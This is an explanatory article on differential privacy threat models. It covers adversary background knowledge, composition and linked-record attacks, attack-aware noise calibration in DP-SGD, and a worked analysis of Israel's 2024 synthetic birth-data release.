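All three adversaries know every other training record. The attack in the middle row, also by Hayes and colleagues, searches for an image whose gradients match the noisy ones. It did far better at large ε than Balle and colleagues' attack on the final model, so the earlier failures were partly due to a weak attack.

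The proven bounds can't explain why reconstruction fails at the top of this range. For a random nine-digit number, the bound on an attacker's chance of reconstructing it reaches 50% at ε ≈ 21 when δ = 0. For a single Gaussian release with δ = 10⁻⁵, Hayes and colleagues' sharper formula reaches 50% at ε ≈ 43. Above these values, a hospital is relying on attackers not having better methods, more access or a shortlist of likely numbers.

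These reconstruction results don't cover membership inference, because an adversary who wants to know whether a record was used has only two possibilities to choose between. At ε = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, a Gaussian release has an effect size above 10, so the worst-case adversary detects the target almost every time. If a model was trained only on patients with HIV, detecting someone's record reveals their diagnosis.

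The same problem arises with any sensitive fact that has few possible values, such as whether a patient has HIV, even if an adversary has no practical way to reconstruct the patient's full record.

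## What goes wrong when the adversary knows more than was assumed?

Most of the lower risk estimates so far depend on the adversary not knowing something, such as the target record, the other patients' records or a shortlist of likely secrets. An estimate no longer applies to an adversary who learns the missing information.

*The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) distinguishes assumptions about nature, meaning the process that generates the data, from assumptions about the adversary. A hospital that treats its patients' blood pressures as draws from a normal distribution makes an assumption about nature. If it adds less noise because of that assumption, it also assumes that no adversary knows more about its patients than the distribution.

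A slightly wrong assumption about how data is distributed can have little effect on the statistics and still let a published result reveal information about individuals. Suppose one clinic rounds its measurements to whole numbers and another records two decimal places. A normal distribution still describes the data well, and the average hardly changes. But if the hospital publishes an exact average of 128.4137 for 100 patients, anyone who knows how the clinics record measurements can tell that at least one patient went to the second clinic, because 100 whole numbers can't have that average.

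### An adversary who knows one patient's features

Privacy can fail even when the assumption about the data is exactly right. Steinke and Ullman give an example that we can restate using a hospital with genetic data on 1,000 patients. Each patient has 100,000 markers and a secret diagnosis, and each of these values is an independent coin toss, coded +1 or −1. To test a formula for predicting the diagnosis, a researcher submits a weight for each marker. For each patient, the hospital multiplies every marker by its weight, adds up the results and multiplies the total by the diagnosis. It then publishes the sum over all patients, plus noise.

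If the weights are all +1 or −1 and are independent of the patients' data, each patient contributes a sum of 100,000 coin tosses. That sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √100,000, or about 316, so noise of about that size seems enough to hide a typical patient.

Now suppose the researcher already knows one patient's markers and submits them as the weights.

1. Each of the target's markers is multiplied by itself, which gives 1. The target therefore contributes +100,000 or −100,000, depending on the diagnosis.
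2. The other 999 patients still contribute about 316 each, in random directions. Their total has a standard deviation of about 9,995.
3. The hospital's noise raises that standard deviation only to about 10,000.

The target's diagnosis stands out by about ten standard deviations, so the researcher can tell what it is from the sign of the published number. The worst-case sensitivity is 200,000, because changing the diagnosis moves the sum from −100,000 to +100,000. If the noise had a standard deviation of 200,000, the researcher would be right only 69% of the time.

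The researcher doesn't need to know the markers exactly. Someone who gets 60% of them right, where guessing would get 50%, still has a signal of two standard deviations, enough to name the diagnosis correctly 98% of the time. Steinke and Ullman suggest that a relative's genome might be enough. They also note that if the researcher can ask more general questions, the number of features the attack needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. For example, ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, enough to single out about one patient in 1,000.

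Even if a hospital refuses weights from outsiders, its training algorithm chooses weights that depend on the patients' data. Steinke and Ullman therefore warn that ruling out queries with such weights takes great care.

### Outliers

Noise set for typical people also fails to protect unusual ones. Steinke and Ullman consider the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who have tested positive for COVID-19. If wealth among employees has a standard deviation of $500,000, replacing one typical employee with another changes the average by around $5,000. Noise of that size would not hide an average above one billion dollars, which would strongly suggest that Jeff Bezos, the company's founder, had tested positive.

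A safer method is to cap each person's wealth at, say, $10 million before averaging. One person can then change the average by at most $100,000, and noise on that scale protects everyone. If anyone has more than $10 million, the published average will be too low, but their privacy is intact. Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about data to argue that a result will be accurate, not that it will be private. Gradient clipping in DP-SGD works the same way.

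### Two harmless releases

An adversary can also learn more from later releases. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (Steinke and Ullman, 2020) describes an employer who can ask its health insurer how many employees have made claims for a certain condition. The exact answer is 416 the day before Alice starts work and 417 after she joins. If nobody else's status has changed, the employer can infer that Alice has the condition.

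Suppose the employer's uncertainty about the number of other cases has a standard deviation of 20. The second count alone then has an effect size of only 1/20 = 0.05. The first count contains no information about Alice, but the two counts together reveal whether she is one of the cases.

If the insurer adds noise, it might publish 420 and then 415, which hides a difference of one. The insurer doesn't need to know whether somebody else has already published the exact first count, because the noise is designed for a worst-case adversary, such as an employer who has that count. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) points out that differentially private releases compose well even with releases anonymised by completely different methods.

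The damage can be greater under *adaptive* composition, where a later question depends on earlier answers. Steinke and Ullman give an example with two algorithms, which we can apply to 10,000 patients, each with an even chance of having some condition.

- The first algorithm publishes a list of everyone's status in which each entry has a 55% chance of being correct. This is differentially private with ε ≈ 0.2.
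- The second algorithm asks the user to guess everyone's status. If the guess is right for more than 52.5% of patients, it publishes the true data. Otherwise it publishes nothing.

The second algorithm satisfies an average-case guarantee because an adversary who knows only the distribution has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of making it publish everything. But if the adversary submits the first algorithm's list as its guess, the second algorithm almost certainly publishes everything, because the list is right for about 55% of patients.

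This problem affects every guarantee that assumes the adversary has limited background knowledge, because an earlier release can supply the missing knowledge. Kaissis and colleagues, citing Desfontaines and Pejó's survey *SoK* (2019), state that no such guarantee is closed under adaptive composition.

### Can a better definition avoid the problem?

Listing more secrets to protect doesn't always avoid the problem, as Bai, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*. Under the *Pufferfish* framework, the hospital lists the secrets it wants to protect and the beliefs an adversary might start with. The guarantee limits how much a release can change the adversary's odds on any secret.

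Suppose there are three patients, each with an even chance of having a condition, and the hospital lists every patient's status as a secret. Each time the mechanism runs, it tosses a coin and publishes one of two facts:

- whether the second and third patients each have the same status as the first, or
- whether the number of patients with the condition is odd or even.

Either fact alone leaves every patient's chance of having the condition at exactly 50%, so the measured leakage is zero. An adversary who gets both facts learns that the second patient differs from the first, that the third matches the first, and that the number of patients with the condition is even. If the first patient didn't have the condition, only the second would, and the total would be odd. So the first and third patients have it and the second doesn't. Revealing the whole dataset takes three runs of the mechanism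 on average, and can take as few as two.

Bai and colleagues also consider protecting against a wider range of initial beliefs. Even with protection against a range of realistic beliefs, a secret can still be revealed after three runs on average. Protecting against every belief under which the records are independent makes Pufferfish equivalent to differential privacy, which removes the benefit of choosing realistic beliefs. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish guarantees add up across releases only if the mechanisms also satisfy certain inequalities. If those inequalities must also survive post-processing, they have to take the same form as the ones in differential privacy.

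Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, reach a similar conclusion from four general requirements:

- Reordering the records or relabelling their values doesn't weaken privacy.
- A private algorithm never reveals nearly the whole dataset.
- The total privacy loss grows more slowly than the number of releases.
- An algorithm can reduce its privacy loss by a factor of k by using about k times as much data.

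They prove that any algorithm that is private by such a measure has a differentially private counterpart that solves the same statistical tasks, but the counterpart may need far more data. With the best known rate of composition, an algorithm that uses 1,000 records could have a counterpart that needs about a million. A weaker definition might therefore still let a hospital use far fewer records. The theorem also covers only independent records.

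### The ordinary guarantee as a limit

A relaxed guarantee doesn't have to fail completely. Kaissis and colleagues prove that if the mechanism is also differentially private, side information can't make their guarantee against an adversary without the target record weaker than the ordinary differential privacy guarantee. The ordinary guarantee also composes, so it still limits what an adversary can learn from several models, even if the relaxed figure no longer means anything. The insurer's exact counts have no such limit, because without noise they aren't differentially private for any finite ε.

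Kaissis and colleagues also give formulas for combining several releases when the hospital fixes the data and settings in advance, and say that this covers standard DP-SGD. But Steinke and Ullman use gradient descent as their example of adaptive composition. The trainer can fix the noise and the number of steps beforehand, but each gradient depends on the model that the earlier noisy steps produced. A hospital would therefore need a separate argument that the relaxed formulas hold despite this dependence before relying on them for a whole training run. The ordinary accounting for DP-SGD already allows for the dependence.

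### When records are linked

An adversary may also know how one person's record relates to another's. In *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020) tested membership inference when all the training records come from one source and the non-members come from elsewhere. For example, a hospital might train only on its own patients, and the attacker would have to distinguish them from patients of other hospitals.

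They trained neural networks with differential privacy and attacked them with standard membership attacks, which could only query the model and didn't know how the records were related. They measured success by *membership advantage*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. If records are independent, differential privacy limits the advantage to

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which is 0.46 at ε = 1.

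The attacks did much better than this on some linked data:

- *Clusters.* Humphries and colleagues used an algorithm to split US census records into two groups with different characteristics, then trained on one group. At ε of 1 or more, the advantage was close to 1, which means almost no errors of either kind.
- *Sex.* A model trained only on women at ε = 0.01 gave the attacker about the same advantage as a model trained without privacy on equal numbers of men and women. When most of the training records were men's, the advantage could be negative, because the model predicted women's incomes more easily and the attack mistook them for members.
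- *Hospitals.* On heart disease records from four institutions, attacks were significantly more successful when the model was trained on one institution's patients than when the records were mixed. On a much larger set of Texas hospital records, training on a single health region increased the advantage only modestly.
- *Data preparation.* Two research groups had extracted records from the same US census in different ways. Attacks could exploit the difference, and DP-SGD did little to stop them.

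The bound fails because changing the source changes every record in the training set, while differential privacy limits the effect of changing one. In the extreme case where all n training records are identical, the guarantee allows output probabilities to differ by a factor of e^(nε), which is e^100 for 10,000 records and ε = 0.01.

Much of this success probably comes from recognising the source of a record rather than the record itself. In the experiments on sex, the models were about as accurate on unused records with the same mix of men and women as on the training records. An attack that relies on how well the model fits a record would therefore struggle to distinguish them. Humphries and colleagues stress that their results don't reveal a flaw in differential privacy. But an attacker who can tell that a patient resembles the people in an HIV clinic's training data may still have learned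 something harmful. A clinic that audits its model using only its own unused records could miss this risk.

### What differential privacy promises about linked records

Researchers have long disagreed about whether differential privacy assumes that records are independent. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) traces the disagreement to a confusion between association and causation. Its example is Ada and her son Byron, who are both thinking of joining a survey about a genetic disease.

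Ada's genes affect the survey's result through her own answer and through Byron's. Suppose the survey has ε = 0.5. If a scientist changed only Ada's answer in the database, the probability of any result would change by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.6. If the scientist instead changed Ada's genes before Byron was born, both answers might change, and the factor could reach e^1, or about 2.7.

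Differential privacy limits only the effect of changing Ada's answer. This limit holds whatever the adversary knows and however closely her answer is related to Byron's. It doesn't limit how much somebody can learn about Ada's genes from the result as a whole. Getting that limit with the same ε requires assuming either that the records are independent or that the adversary already knows all the others. Tschantz and colleagues argue that some authors have mistaken these extra conditions for assumptions of differential privacy.

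Infectious diseases can link many more records. Bai and colleagues point out that if a patient has infected their relatives, the relatives' records still hold strong clues about the patient after the patient's own record is removed. A baseline with no risk to the patient would have to leave out everyone the patient might have infected, directly or through others. That could be the whole dataset, and a release that had to look almost the same without any data would be useless.

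Bai and colleagues instead describe how a patient's influence declines with distance. A patient may be very likely to infect close family, less likely to infect friends and only slightly likely to infect acquaintances. The hospital can use these estimates to choose an ordinary ε that gives the Pufferfish guarantee it wants, and these guarantees add up across releases. The method requires an upper limit on the patient's influence, and a looser limit means more noise.

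Definitions that model partial knowledge can handle linked records worse than ordinary differential privacy. As described earlier, noiseless privacy can treat a less informed adversary as the greater threat, and distributional differential privacy permits publishing an entire database if every record has a duplicate. Desfontaines and colleagues add that the second problem can arise without exact duplicates. The better the other records predict the target's, the more accurately a simulator can fill in the missing record, and the smaller ε becomes. So ε can be smallest when the other records reveal the most about the target to an adversary.

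Desfontaines and colleagues apply the causal idea to fix both examples. They draw the data, including all the links between records, and only then change the target's record. In a large drug trial, changing one patient's record afterwards barely changes the average, so publishing the average counts as private. In a database of duplicates, the changed record no longer matches its copy, so publishing the whole database does not count as private. Links between records can still cause problems when the adversary has partial knowledge, so they also require that knowledge to be independent of the protected fact.

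### Can limits on knowledge still be useful?

Steinke and Ullman accept that average-case guarantees might be useful in specific applications. *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy* (2011) suggests that the failure to compose may be an acceptable limitation if an organisation intends to publish a dataset only once. That condition is more plausible for a one-off survey than for a hospital that updates its model every year, and meeting it doesn't rule out releases by other organisations.

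Organisations often complain about the accuracy they lose to differential privacy. In the PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines argues that dismissing these complaints is inadequate, and that it is worth working out how much protection an adversary's uncertainty provides.

An analysis that assumes the adversary's knowledge is limited can state that limit as a number, such as how many votes in a referendum the adversary doesn't know. The guarantee then weakens gradually as that number falls. Desfontaines concedes, however, that it is difficult to get results that don't depend on fragile assumptions about the exact form of the adversary's uncertainty.

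Relaxed guarantees can also compose if the releases aren't too closely related. The thesis measures how much the first result changes the privacy loss of the second, and adds this amount to the two separate losses. If an online service publishes how many people used a feature each day, and each person's use is independent from day to day, the extra amount is zero. For the insurer's two counts it is infinite, because the first count removes all uncertainty about the second except for Alice's status. *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026) gives more general bounds for adversaries with limited knowledge and, unlike earlier work, doesn't require new randomness in the data before each release.

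A publisher can also add a little noise to get what the thesis calls a double guarantee. In the earlier referendum, each unknown voter has between a 10% and a 90% chance of voting Yes. By the earlier formula, the uncertainty about 100,000 unknown votes gives ε ≈ 0.16 at δ = 10⁻⁸. This ε rises as the adversary learns more votes, and it passes 0.5 when about 10,300 are still unknown. Laplace noise with scale 2 gives ε = 0.5 even against an adversary who knows every other vote, so once fewer votes than that are unknown, the noise gives the better guarantee. Its standard deviation is about 2.8 votes, which hardly matters among 10 million. With this noise, an adversary who knew every other vote and started from even odds would guess the last one correctly at most 61% of the time.

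Noise protects a vote from an adversary who knows all the others only if the noise gives a small ε by itself. With Laplace noise of scale 0.1 added to the vote count, ε is 10, and such an adversary would guess the last vote correctly 99.7% of the time.

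## What does noise set for a relaxed adversary gain, and what does it cost?

A little noise hardly changes a count of 10 million votes, but the noise in private training can greatly reduce a neural network's accuracy. Assuming a weaker adversary allows less noise. Kaissis and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 14 percentage points this way, but the worst-case ε rose from 1 to about 6. Other work achieves similar gains without assuming a weaker adversary.

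### From an acceptable risk to an amount of noise

*Calibration* means finding the smallest amount of noise that meets a privacy target. Developers usually choose the target as a pair of ε and δ, but they can also start from the attack:

1. Choose a false positive rate α and the highest power that is acceptable at that rate.
2. Choose an adversary. Its trade-off function gives its power at any noise level.
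3. Find the smallest noise at which the adversary's power stays within the cap.

For Gaussian noise and the worst-case adversary, the answer is

σ = Δ / (Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)),

where β is the miss rate. At α = 5% and a power of 26%, β is 74% and the denominator is 1.64 − 0.64 = 1, so σ = Δ. For other adversaries and for whole training runs, a computer can search for the noise level, because more noise always means less power.

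A relaxed adversary has less power at any given noise level, so the search stops at a smaller σ.

### The accuracy gains

Kaissis and colleagues tested noise set for a relaxed adversary on three tasks. They first trained models with DP-SGD to a chosen ε against the worst-case adversary. They then looked for the noise level that would hold an adversary without the target record to the same error rates, and retrained with that noise and all other settings unchanged. No noise level gives an exact match because the two adversaries' trade-off functions have different shapes, so they found the two levels that bracket the target most closely and used the more cautious one.

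- For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image network (ResNet-9) from scratch for 1,000 steps.
- For SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they retrained the last three layers of BERT, a language model with 105 million parameters, for 405 steps.
- For ImageNet, they retrained the last 12 layers of an image network (ResNet-18) that already knew a public collection of photographs of places.

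| Task | Target ε | Accuracy, noise for the worst-case adversary | Accuracy, noise for the relaxed adversary | Worst-case ε with the reduced noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 67% | 81% | About 6 |
| SNLI | 1 | 78% | 80% | About 2.5 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 46% | 48% | About 19 |

The standard deviation over five runs was 1 point for CIFAR-10 and half a point for SNLI. The paper gives none for ImageNet.

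The last column comes from the paper's appendix, which calls the conversion hypothetical and says the true worst-case guarantees "remain the same" for both sets of models. This is wrong because the standard guarantee depends on the noise, and the second set of models had less of it. A hospital willing to accept a worst-case ε of 6 on CIFAR-10 could have used the same reduced noise and reached the same 81% without invoking a relaxed adversary. The gain is also about what one would expect from a larger ε, judging by the CIFAR-10 results that Modi and colleagues cite.

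### What the worst-case adversary gains

The accuracy figures don't show what happens if the attacker turns out to have the target record. The table shows this for a single Gaussian release. In every row, the hospital limits the adversary it planned for to 26% power at a 5% false positive rate. The dimension d is the number of values the hospital releases. The last three columns describe an adversary who has the target record.

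| Adversary the hospital plans for | Effect size μ | Reduction in noise | Worst-case power at α = 5% | Worst-case power at α = 0.1% | Worst-case ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 1.00 | None | 26% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Without the target record, d = 1 | 1.31 | 24% | 37% | 3.8% | 6.0 |
| Without the target record, d = 10 | 2.20 | 55% | 71% | 19% | 11 |
| Without the target record, d = 100 | 3.80 | 74% | 98% | 76% | 23 |

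In one dimension, noise set for a relaxed adversary is moderately smaller and gives moderately weaker protection against a worst-case adversary. The noise reduction falls from 38% if the hospital caps power at 13% to about 10% if it caps power at 91%, because a strong signal is easy to detect even without knowing its sign.

With 100 numbers, the hospital can cut the noise by three quarters, but the guarantee then depends almost entirely on the attacker not having the record. An attacker who has it reaches a power of 98%, far above the 26% cap. Even a rough guess at the record is enough to exceed the cap. At μ = 3.8, a guess at the target's direction with a cosine similarity of 0.26 gives a power of 26%, and one with a similarity of 0.5 gives 60%. For a model with 1.5 million parameters, the same calibration would allow an effect size of about 42, and a cosine similarity of 0.024 would be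 enough to reach the cap.

### Why the saving on CIFAR-10 was so large

Kaissis and colleagues don't say which dimension they used to calibrate the noise for training. They probably used d = 1, as they do for most of the paper, including for reconstruction bounds on the same three tasks. But in one dimension, as shown earlier, assuming the adversary lacks the record can lower ε by at most about 0.7, much less than the reported drop from about 6 to 1 on CIFAR-10.

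The likely explanation is how the calculation combines the 1,000 training steps. According to the appendix, Kaissis and colleagues worked out the distribution of the adversary's test statistic at each step, then combined these distributions. Their test statistic is the size of the output, so this method discards the sign at every step instead of once.

Suppose a hospital releases one number at each of 100 steps, and the target shifts every number in the same direction with an effect size of 0.1. An adversary who doesn't know the direction can add up the 100 numbers and look at the size of the total. The combined effect size is 1, which gives a power of 17% at a 5% false positive rate. An adversary who squares each number before adding has a power of 5.8%, the same as if the hospital had released 100 numbers at once and the target had shifted them in an unknown direction. So assuming that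 the adversary squares first can justify the same noise reduction for 1,000 steps in one dimension as for one release in 1,000 dimensions.

The game allows the adversary to add the releases first, and Kaissis and colleagues' formula for repeated releases assumes that the adversary averages them. So if the target's gradient points the same way at every step, the relaxed ε of the 81% model is probably above 5, not 1. A guarantee for every possible target has to cover this case, even though real gradients change direction.

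The size of the reduction in noise can be estimated. A standard approximation for long training runs gives the whole run an effect size of

μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/z²) − 1)),

where q is the chance that a record enters a batch, T is the number of steps and z is the noise multiplier. The original CIFAR-10 run had q = 0.08, T = 1,000 and z = 10.5, so μ ≈ 0.25. A worst-case ε of 6 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.3 and a noise multiplier of roughly 2. So the hospital would be adding about 80% less noise, and the worst-case adversary's power at a 5% false positive rate would rise from about 8% to more than a third.

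### Less noise against the same adversary

*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez et al., 2024) still assumes a worst-case adversary, but reduces the noise by removing a wasteful step from the calculation.

Suppose the hospital again wants to cap power at 26% at a 5% false positive rate. The usual method first finds an ε that guarantees the cap. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound 1 − β ≤ e^ε · α + δ gives ε = 1.65. The method then finds the Gaussian noise that achieves this ε, which is σ = 2.4Δ. But at that noise level the worst-case adversary's power is only 11%. Solving for σ directly from the cap, with the formula above, gives σ = Δ.

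The two-stage method adds more noise than necessary because a single pair of ε and δ must account for every mechanism that satisfies it, including ones that leak much more than Gaussian noise does at a 5% false positive rate. Kulynych and colleagues call their direct method *attack-aware calibration*.

DP-SGD has no simple formula for σ, so the calibration method computes the trade-off function of a whole run numerically. It tracks the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio with and without the target, adding up the contributions from each step. This takes about half a second per noise level, and the full search for σ takes about a minute for a run of 10,000 steps. Earlier methods needed one to six minutes for a single noise level.

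In simulations with 10,000 steps and q = 0.001, direct calibration needed up to half as much noise as the two-stage method. Kulynych and colleagues also measured how much accuracy this recovers:

- They fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. At the same cap on the worst-case adversary's power, direct calibration raised accuracy by up to 18.3 percentage points. This figure comes from a single training run per noise level.
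- They published a table of how many people in a census sample had each of 16 levels of education. With a false positive rate of 10% and a miss rate of 75%, the average error fell from about three wrong counts to one, over 100 simulated releases.

Here too, adding less noise weakens protection, but the hospital loses only protection that it had not intended to provide. In the example above, ε rises from 1.65 to 4.4, and the worst-case adversary's power at a 0.1% false positive rate rises from 0.4% to 1.8%. The intended cap still holds against an attacker who has the target record and all the other records.

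The hospital also has to choose which measure of risk to cap. Developers often use the membership advantage defined earlier, the power minus the false positive rate. Calibrating directly to an advantage reduces the noise even more, by up to a factor of 3.5 in the simulations, but an attacker who makes few false accusations may then do much better. If the hospital caps the advantage at 0.5, the attacker guesses correctly at most 75% of the time, but the attacker's power at a 10% false positive rate can be 30 percentage points higher than with the two-stage method. That is the worst case over all mechanisms, and the increase is smaller for Gaussian noise. Kulynych and colleagues recommend capping power at a low false positive rate instead.

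They add that a mechanism that occasionally publishes a full record needs a small δ as well as the cap, but DP-SGD doesn't fail in this way.

Their method can also calculate guarantees for DP-SGD against the adversary in Kaissis and colleagues' game, for which no efficient method existed before. A hospital that used it this way would still face the drawbacks in the table above if the attacker had the record.

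### Extensions to other attacks and training methods

*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* applies the same approach to the informed adversary described earlier, who knows every record but the target. The same bound holds for re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction. The adversary's chance of success is at most 1 − f(κ), where f is the mechanism's trade-off function and κ is the chance of success without seeing the output.

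In one experiment, the developer of a text classifier wanted to limit the increase in an attacker's chance of reconstruction to 15 percentage points, whatever the starting chance. The new bound allowed about 20% less noise than an older analysis by Balle and colleagues, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%. Both analyses assume the same adversary, so the whole gain comes from a more exact calculation.

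The paper warns that a developer can make the risk look small by assuming too low a κ. With Gaussian noise, limiting the increase in the attacker's success rate to 15 percentage points for every κ requires an effect size of at most 0.38. If the developer considers only secrets with a one in 10,000 chance of being guessed, like the key-box code, the same limit allows an effect size of 2.7, which needs only a seventh of the noise. At that noise level, the bound on success is 99.6% for a yes-or-no diagnosis that the attacker could already guess half the time. So an assumption about the attacker's prior knowledge can be wrong even when the rest of the threat model is worst-case.

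Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD*, replace the search for σ with a formula. They study a version of DP-SGD that uses every record exactly once in each pass through the data, at a randomly chosen step. With M steps per pass and E passes, an attacker who starts from even odds is right with probability at most

½ + ¼√((1 + (e^(1/z²) − 1)/M)^E − 1).

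The term e^(1/z²) − 1 measures how much the target stands out in the step that uses it. Dividing by M accounts for the attacker not knowing which step that is, and raising to the power E combines the passes. For M = 100, E = 10 and a 55% cap on correct guesses, solving for z gives 1.74.

The formula gives slightly more noise than necessary. Ertan and van Dijk also compute the exact amount numerically, which takes about ten seconds to find and up to eleven minutes to certify. In their main experiments, the exact amount was 13.0% to 20.2% less than the formula's, which raised average accuracy by 0.43 to 2.38 points across four image and text models. With a cap of 55%, the exact noise corresponds to ε ≈ 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵, whereas the two-stage method would have required ε = 0.2.

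They prove that no analysis based only on M, E and z can justify less noise than the exact value. Reducing the noise further would require assuming a weaker adversary or using facts about the particular model and data. To test whether attackers can reach the cap on accuracy, they attacked two kinds of trained model using only the final parameters, with the cap set at 55%. On a simple linear model, built so that the target's gradient never changes, the attack was right 55.2% of the time, which is well within the margin of error of the cap. On an image network, two attacks were right 51.3% and 51.0% of the time. The image network results might mean that real networks need less noise, or only that better attacks exist.

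This method caps the attacker's accuracy, so it has the weakness that Kulynych and colleagues describe. A cap of 55% alone allows a power of up to 10.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ertan and van Dijk don't derive the full trade-off function, which they say may matter for protection at low false positive rates.

*Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) applies attack-aware calibration to programs that generate artificial records resembling real ones. If the program's guarantee has the Gaussian form, the developer can calculate μ directly from the chosen error rates. Otherwise, they search over the noise settings, as with DP-SGD.

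### Designing the noise around a stated attacker

*Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (Bell, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) makes a particular attacker part of the design. A data holder, Alice, imagines two people who will see her release. Bob wants to learn about the population, and Eve wants to learn about the records. Alice specifies what each of them believes beforehand and how much each loses by being wrong. She then chooses the release that best balances Bob's accuracy against Eve's, using one number to weight leakage.

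This lets Alice rank any two ways of releasing the data, whereas differential privacy only guarantees that a mechanism meets a threshold. But she has to specify Eve's beliefs and aims before seeing the data, and a real attacker's may differ. Bell and colleagues illustrate the method only on simple models. They also show that a differential privacy guarantee limits how well Eve can do on average, whatever her beliefs, so Alice could use one in case her assumptions about Eve are wrong.

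*Predictability as a Fine-Grained Measure for Privacy* (2026) shapes the noise to a specific model and to how an attacker might learn some of its training records. For linear regression, the method adds more noise in directions where the model fits badly or the data are sparse. A model that fits well loses less accuracy this way than with equal noise in every direction. Calculating the noise takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which rules out large networks.

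A hospital could apply this noise to the output of a model it had already trained with differential privacy. The original guarantee would still hold in full, because post-processing cannot weaken it, and the extra noise would help protect against the attacker the hospital had in mind.

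## How should a designer choose and report a threat model?

Noise calibrated to a particular attacker protects patients only if the hospital's assumptions about that attacker are correct. The hospital can enforce some of these assumptions, for example by computing every gradient on its own machines, but it can't stop a patient's brother from knowing the patient's diagnosis.

### Assumptions to enforce and assumptions to hope for

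| Assumption | What keeps it true | How it could fail later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside sees the training steps | The hospital trains in-house and deletes its checkpoints | Someone copied a checkpoint, or a backup survives |
| Outsiders can only send prompts | The hospital hosts the model and limits queries | A break-in, or a decision to give clinics the parameters |
| No attacker chose the initial parameters | The hospital starts from random ones | A later version builds on a downloaded model |
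| Nobody outside has many of the other records | Partly the hospital's own security | A breach, or a clinic that kept the notes it supplied |
| Nobody outside has the target record | Nothing the hospital does | A relative, an insurer or the patient shares it |
| The target's secret is hard to guess | Nothing the hospital does | Other data narrows down the possibilities |

The hospital can enforce the first three. It has to delete checkpoints only once, but it has to maintain query limits for as long as the model is in use. But an enforceable assumption doesn't necessarily justify a smaller ε. For instance, hiding the training steps has not lowered the proven ε for neural networks.

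If raw records leak, the guarantee no longer protects the patients they belong to. For everyone else, a worst-case guarantee still holds, but a relaxed one may not. In the earlier sum of 10,000 blood pressure changes, a leak of 99% of the records would raise the effect size for the remaining patients from 0.10 to 0.71. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, goes further in a draft of its guidelines on differential privacy, warning that a leak of the raw data would completely nullify the guarantee for that dataset.

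A relative does not need a data breach, because they may already know when the patient was ill and what treatment followed, and their own genome may be close enough to the patient's for the genetic attack described earlier.

Nanayakkara and Hullman (2024), in *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy*, recommend estimating what adversaries could believe about a person before the release. For example, health insurers may already buy estimates of personal information from data brokers, in which case protecting one more dataset achieves little. The protection would matter more if a new law restricted the brokers. Nanayakkara and Hullman also suggest interviewing the people in the data about which attacks worry them, with particular attention to vulnerable groups.

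They first ask whether the organisation has to publish anything. They warn that if nothing requires it to collect and publish the data, differential privacy can become an excuse for invasive data gathering.

### A worked example: Israel's birth data

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health published artificial records based on about 166,000 single births in 2014. Each record has six attributes: birth month, the mother's age, her number of live births, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight. Cummings and colleagues started their threat model for this release with what was already public.

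The ministry and Israel's statistics bureau publish yearly totals for every attribute and for some pairs of attributes, without differential privacy. These totals are coarser than the new release. For the week of pregnancy, they only separate births before week 37 from later ones, while the release has six categories. Approved medical researchers can also analyse the original records in a secure environment and export a limited number of statistics, which may later appear in journals. Cummings and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker could choose some of those statistics, an assumption they acknowledge overstates the attacker's power.

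They consider three attackers.

| Attacker | What it already has | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| One of Israel's four state-mandated health organisations | Complete records for its own members | The records of other people's births |
| A chain of baby shops | The baby's sex and birth date, guessed from purchases | Missing details, such as how many children a customer has |
| A curious individual | No records | To single out a person, infer a detail or reconstruct a record |

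The curious individual might be a neighbour interested in one family, or a journalist who wants to show that the release exposes somebody. All three adversaries see only the published records and the results of the ministry's quality checks. The ministry enforces this assumption by keeping the program that generated the records private, but it can't change what the health organisation knows.

The baseline for each is the same attacker without the release.

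The ministry didn't derive ε from any such analysis. It had no established method for setting ε, so it used three rules of thumb:

- Spend as little ε as possible on checking the quality of the artificial data, while keeping the checks accurate enough.
- Spend as little as possible on generating the data, provided that the result has at least a 10% chance of passing all seven quality checks.
- Keep the total at 10 or below, in the middle of the range that earlier releases had used.

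The total ε came to 9.98. Cummings and colleagues object that earlier releases involved very different data, so the same ε may not give comparable protection. They don't propose another value, but argue that the designers could have evaluated the three attacks, by calculation or experiment, and shown the results to stakeholders.

We can roughly estimate what they would have found by using the limit on the probability of a correct guess from Swanberg and colleagues, setting δ to 0 and assuming that ε covers replacing a record.

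- *The shop.* If it has a one in three chance of guessing how many children a customer has, the limit is 99.99%.
- *The neighbour.* If the neighbour has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing the rest of a record, the limit is 96%. At one in a million, it is 2%.

So ε = 9.98 guarantees the shop's customers almost nothing. The shop would probably do far worse than the limit, because it knows much less than the worst-case adversary, but nobody has calculated how much worse. A health organisation that covered half the births would come closer to the worst-case adversary, but it would still lack about 83,000 records.

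The privacy unit matters too. A mother who gave birth in both January and December has two records, so if ε applies to a single birth, it doubles to 19.96 for her.

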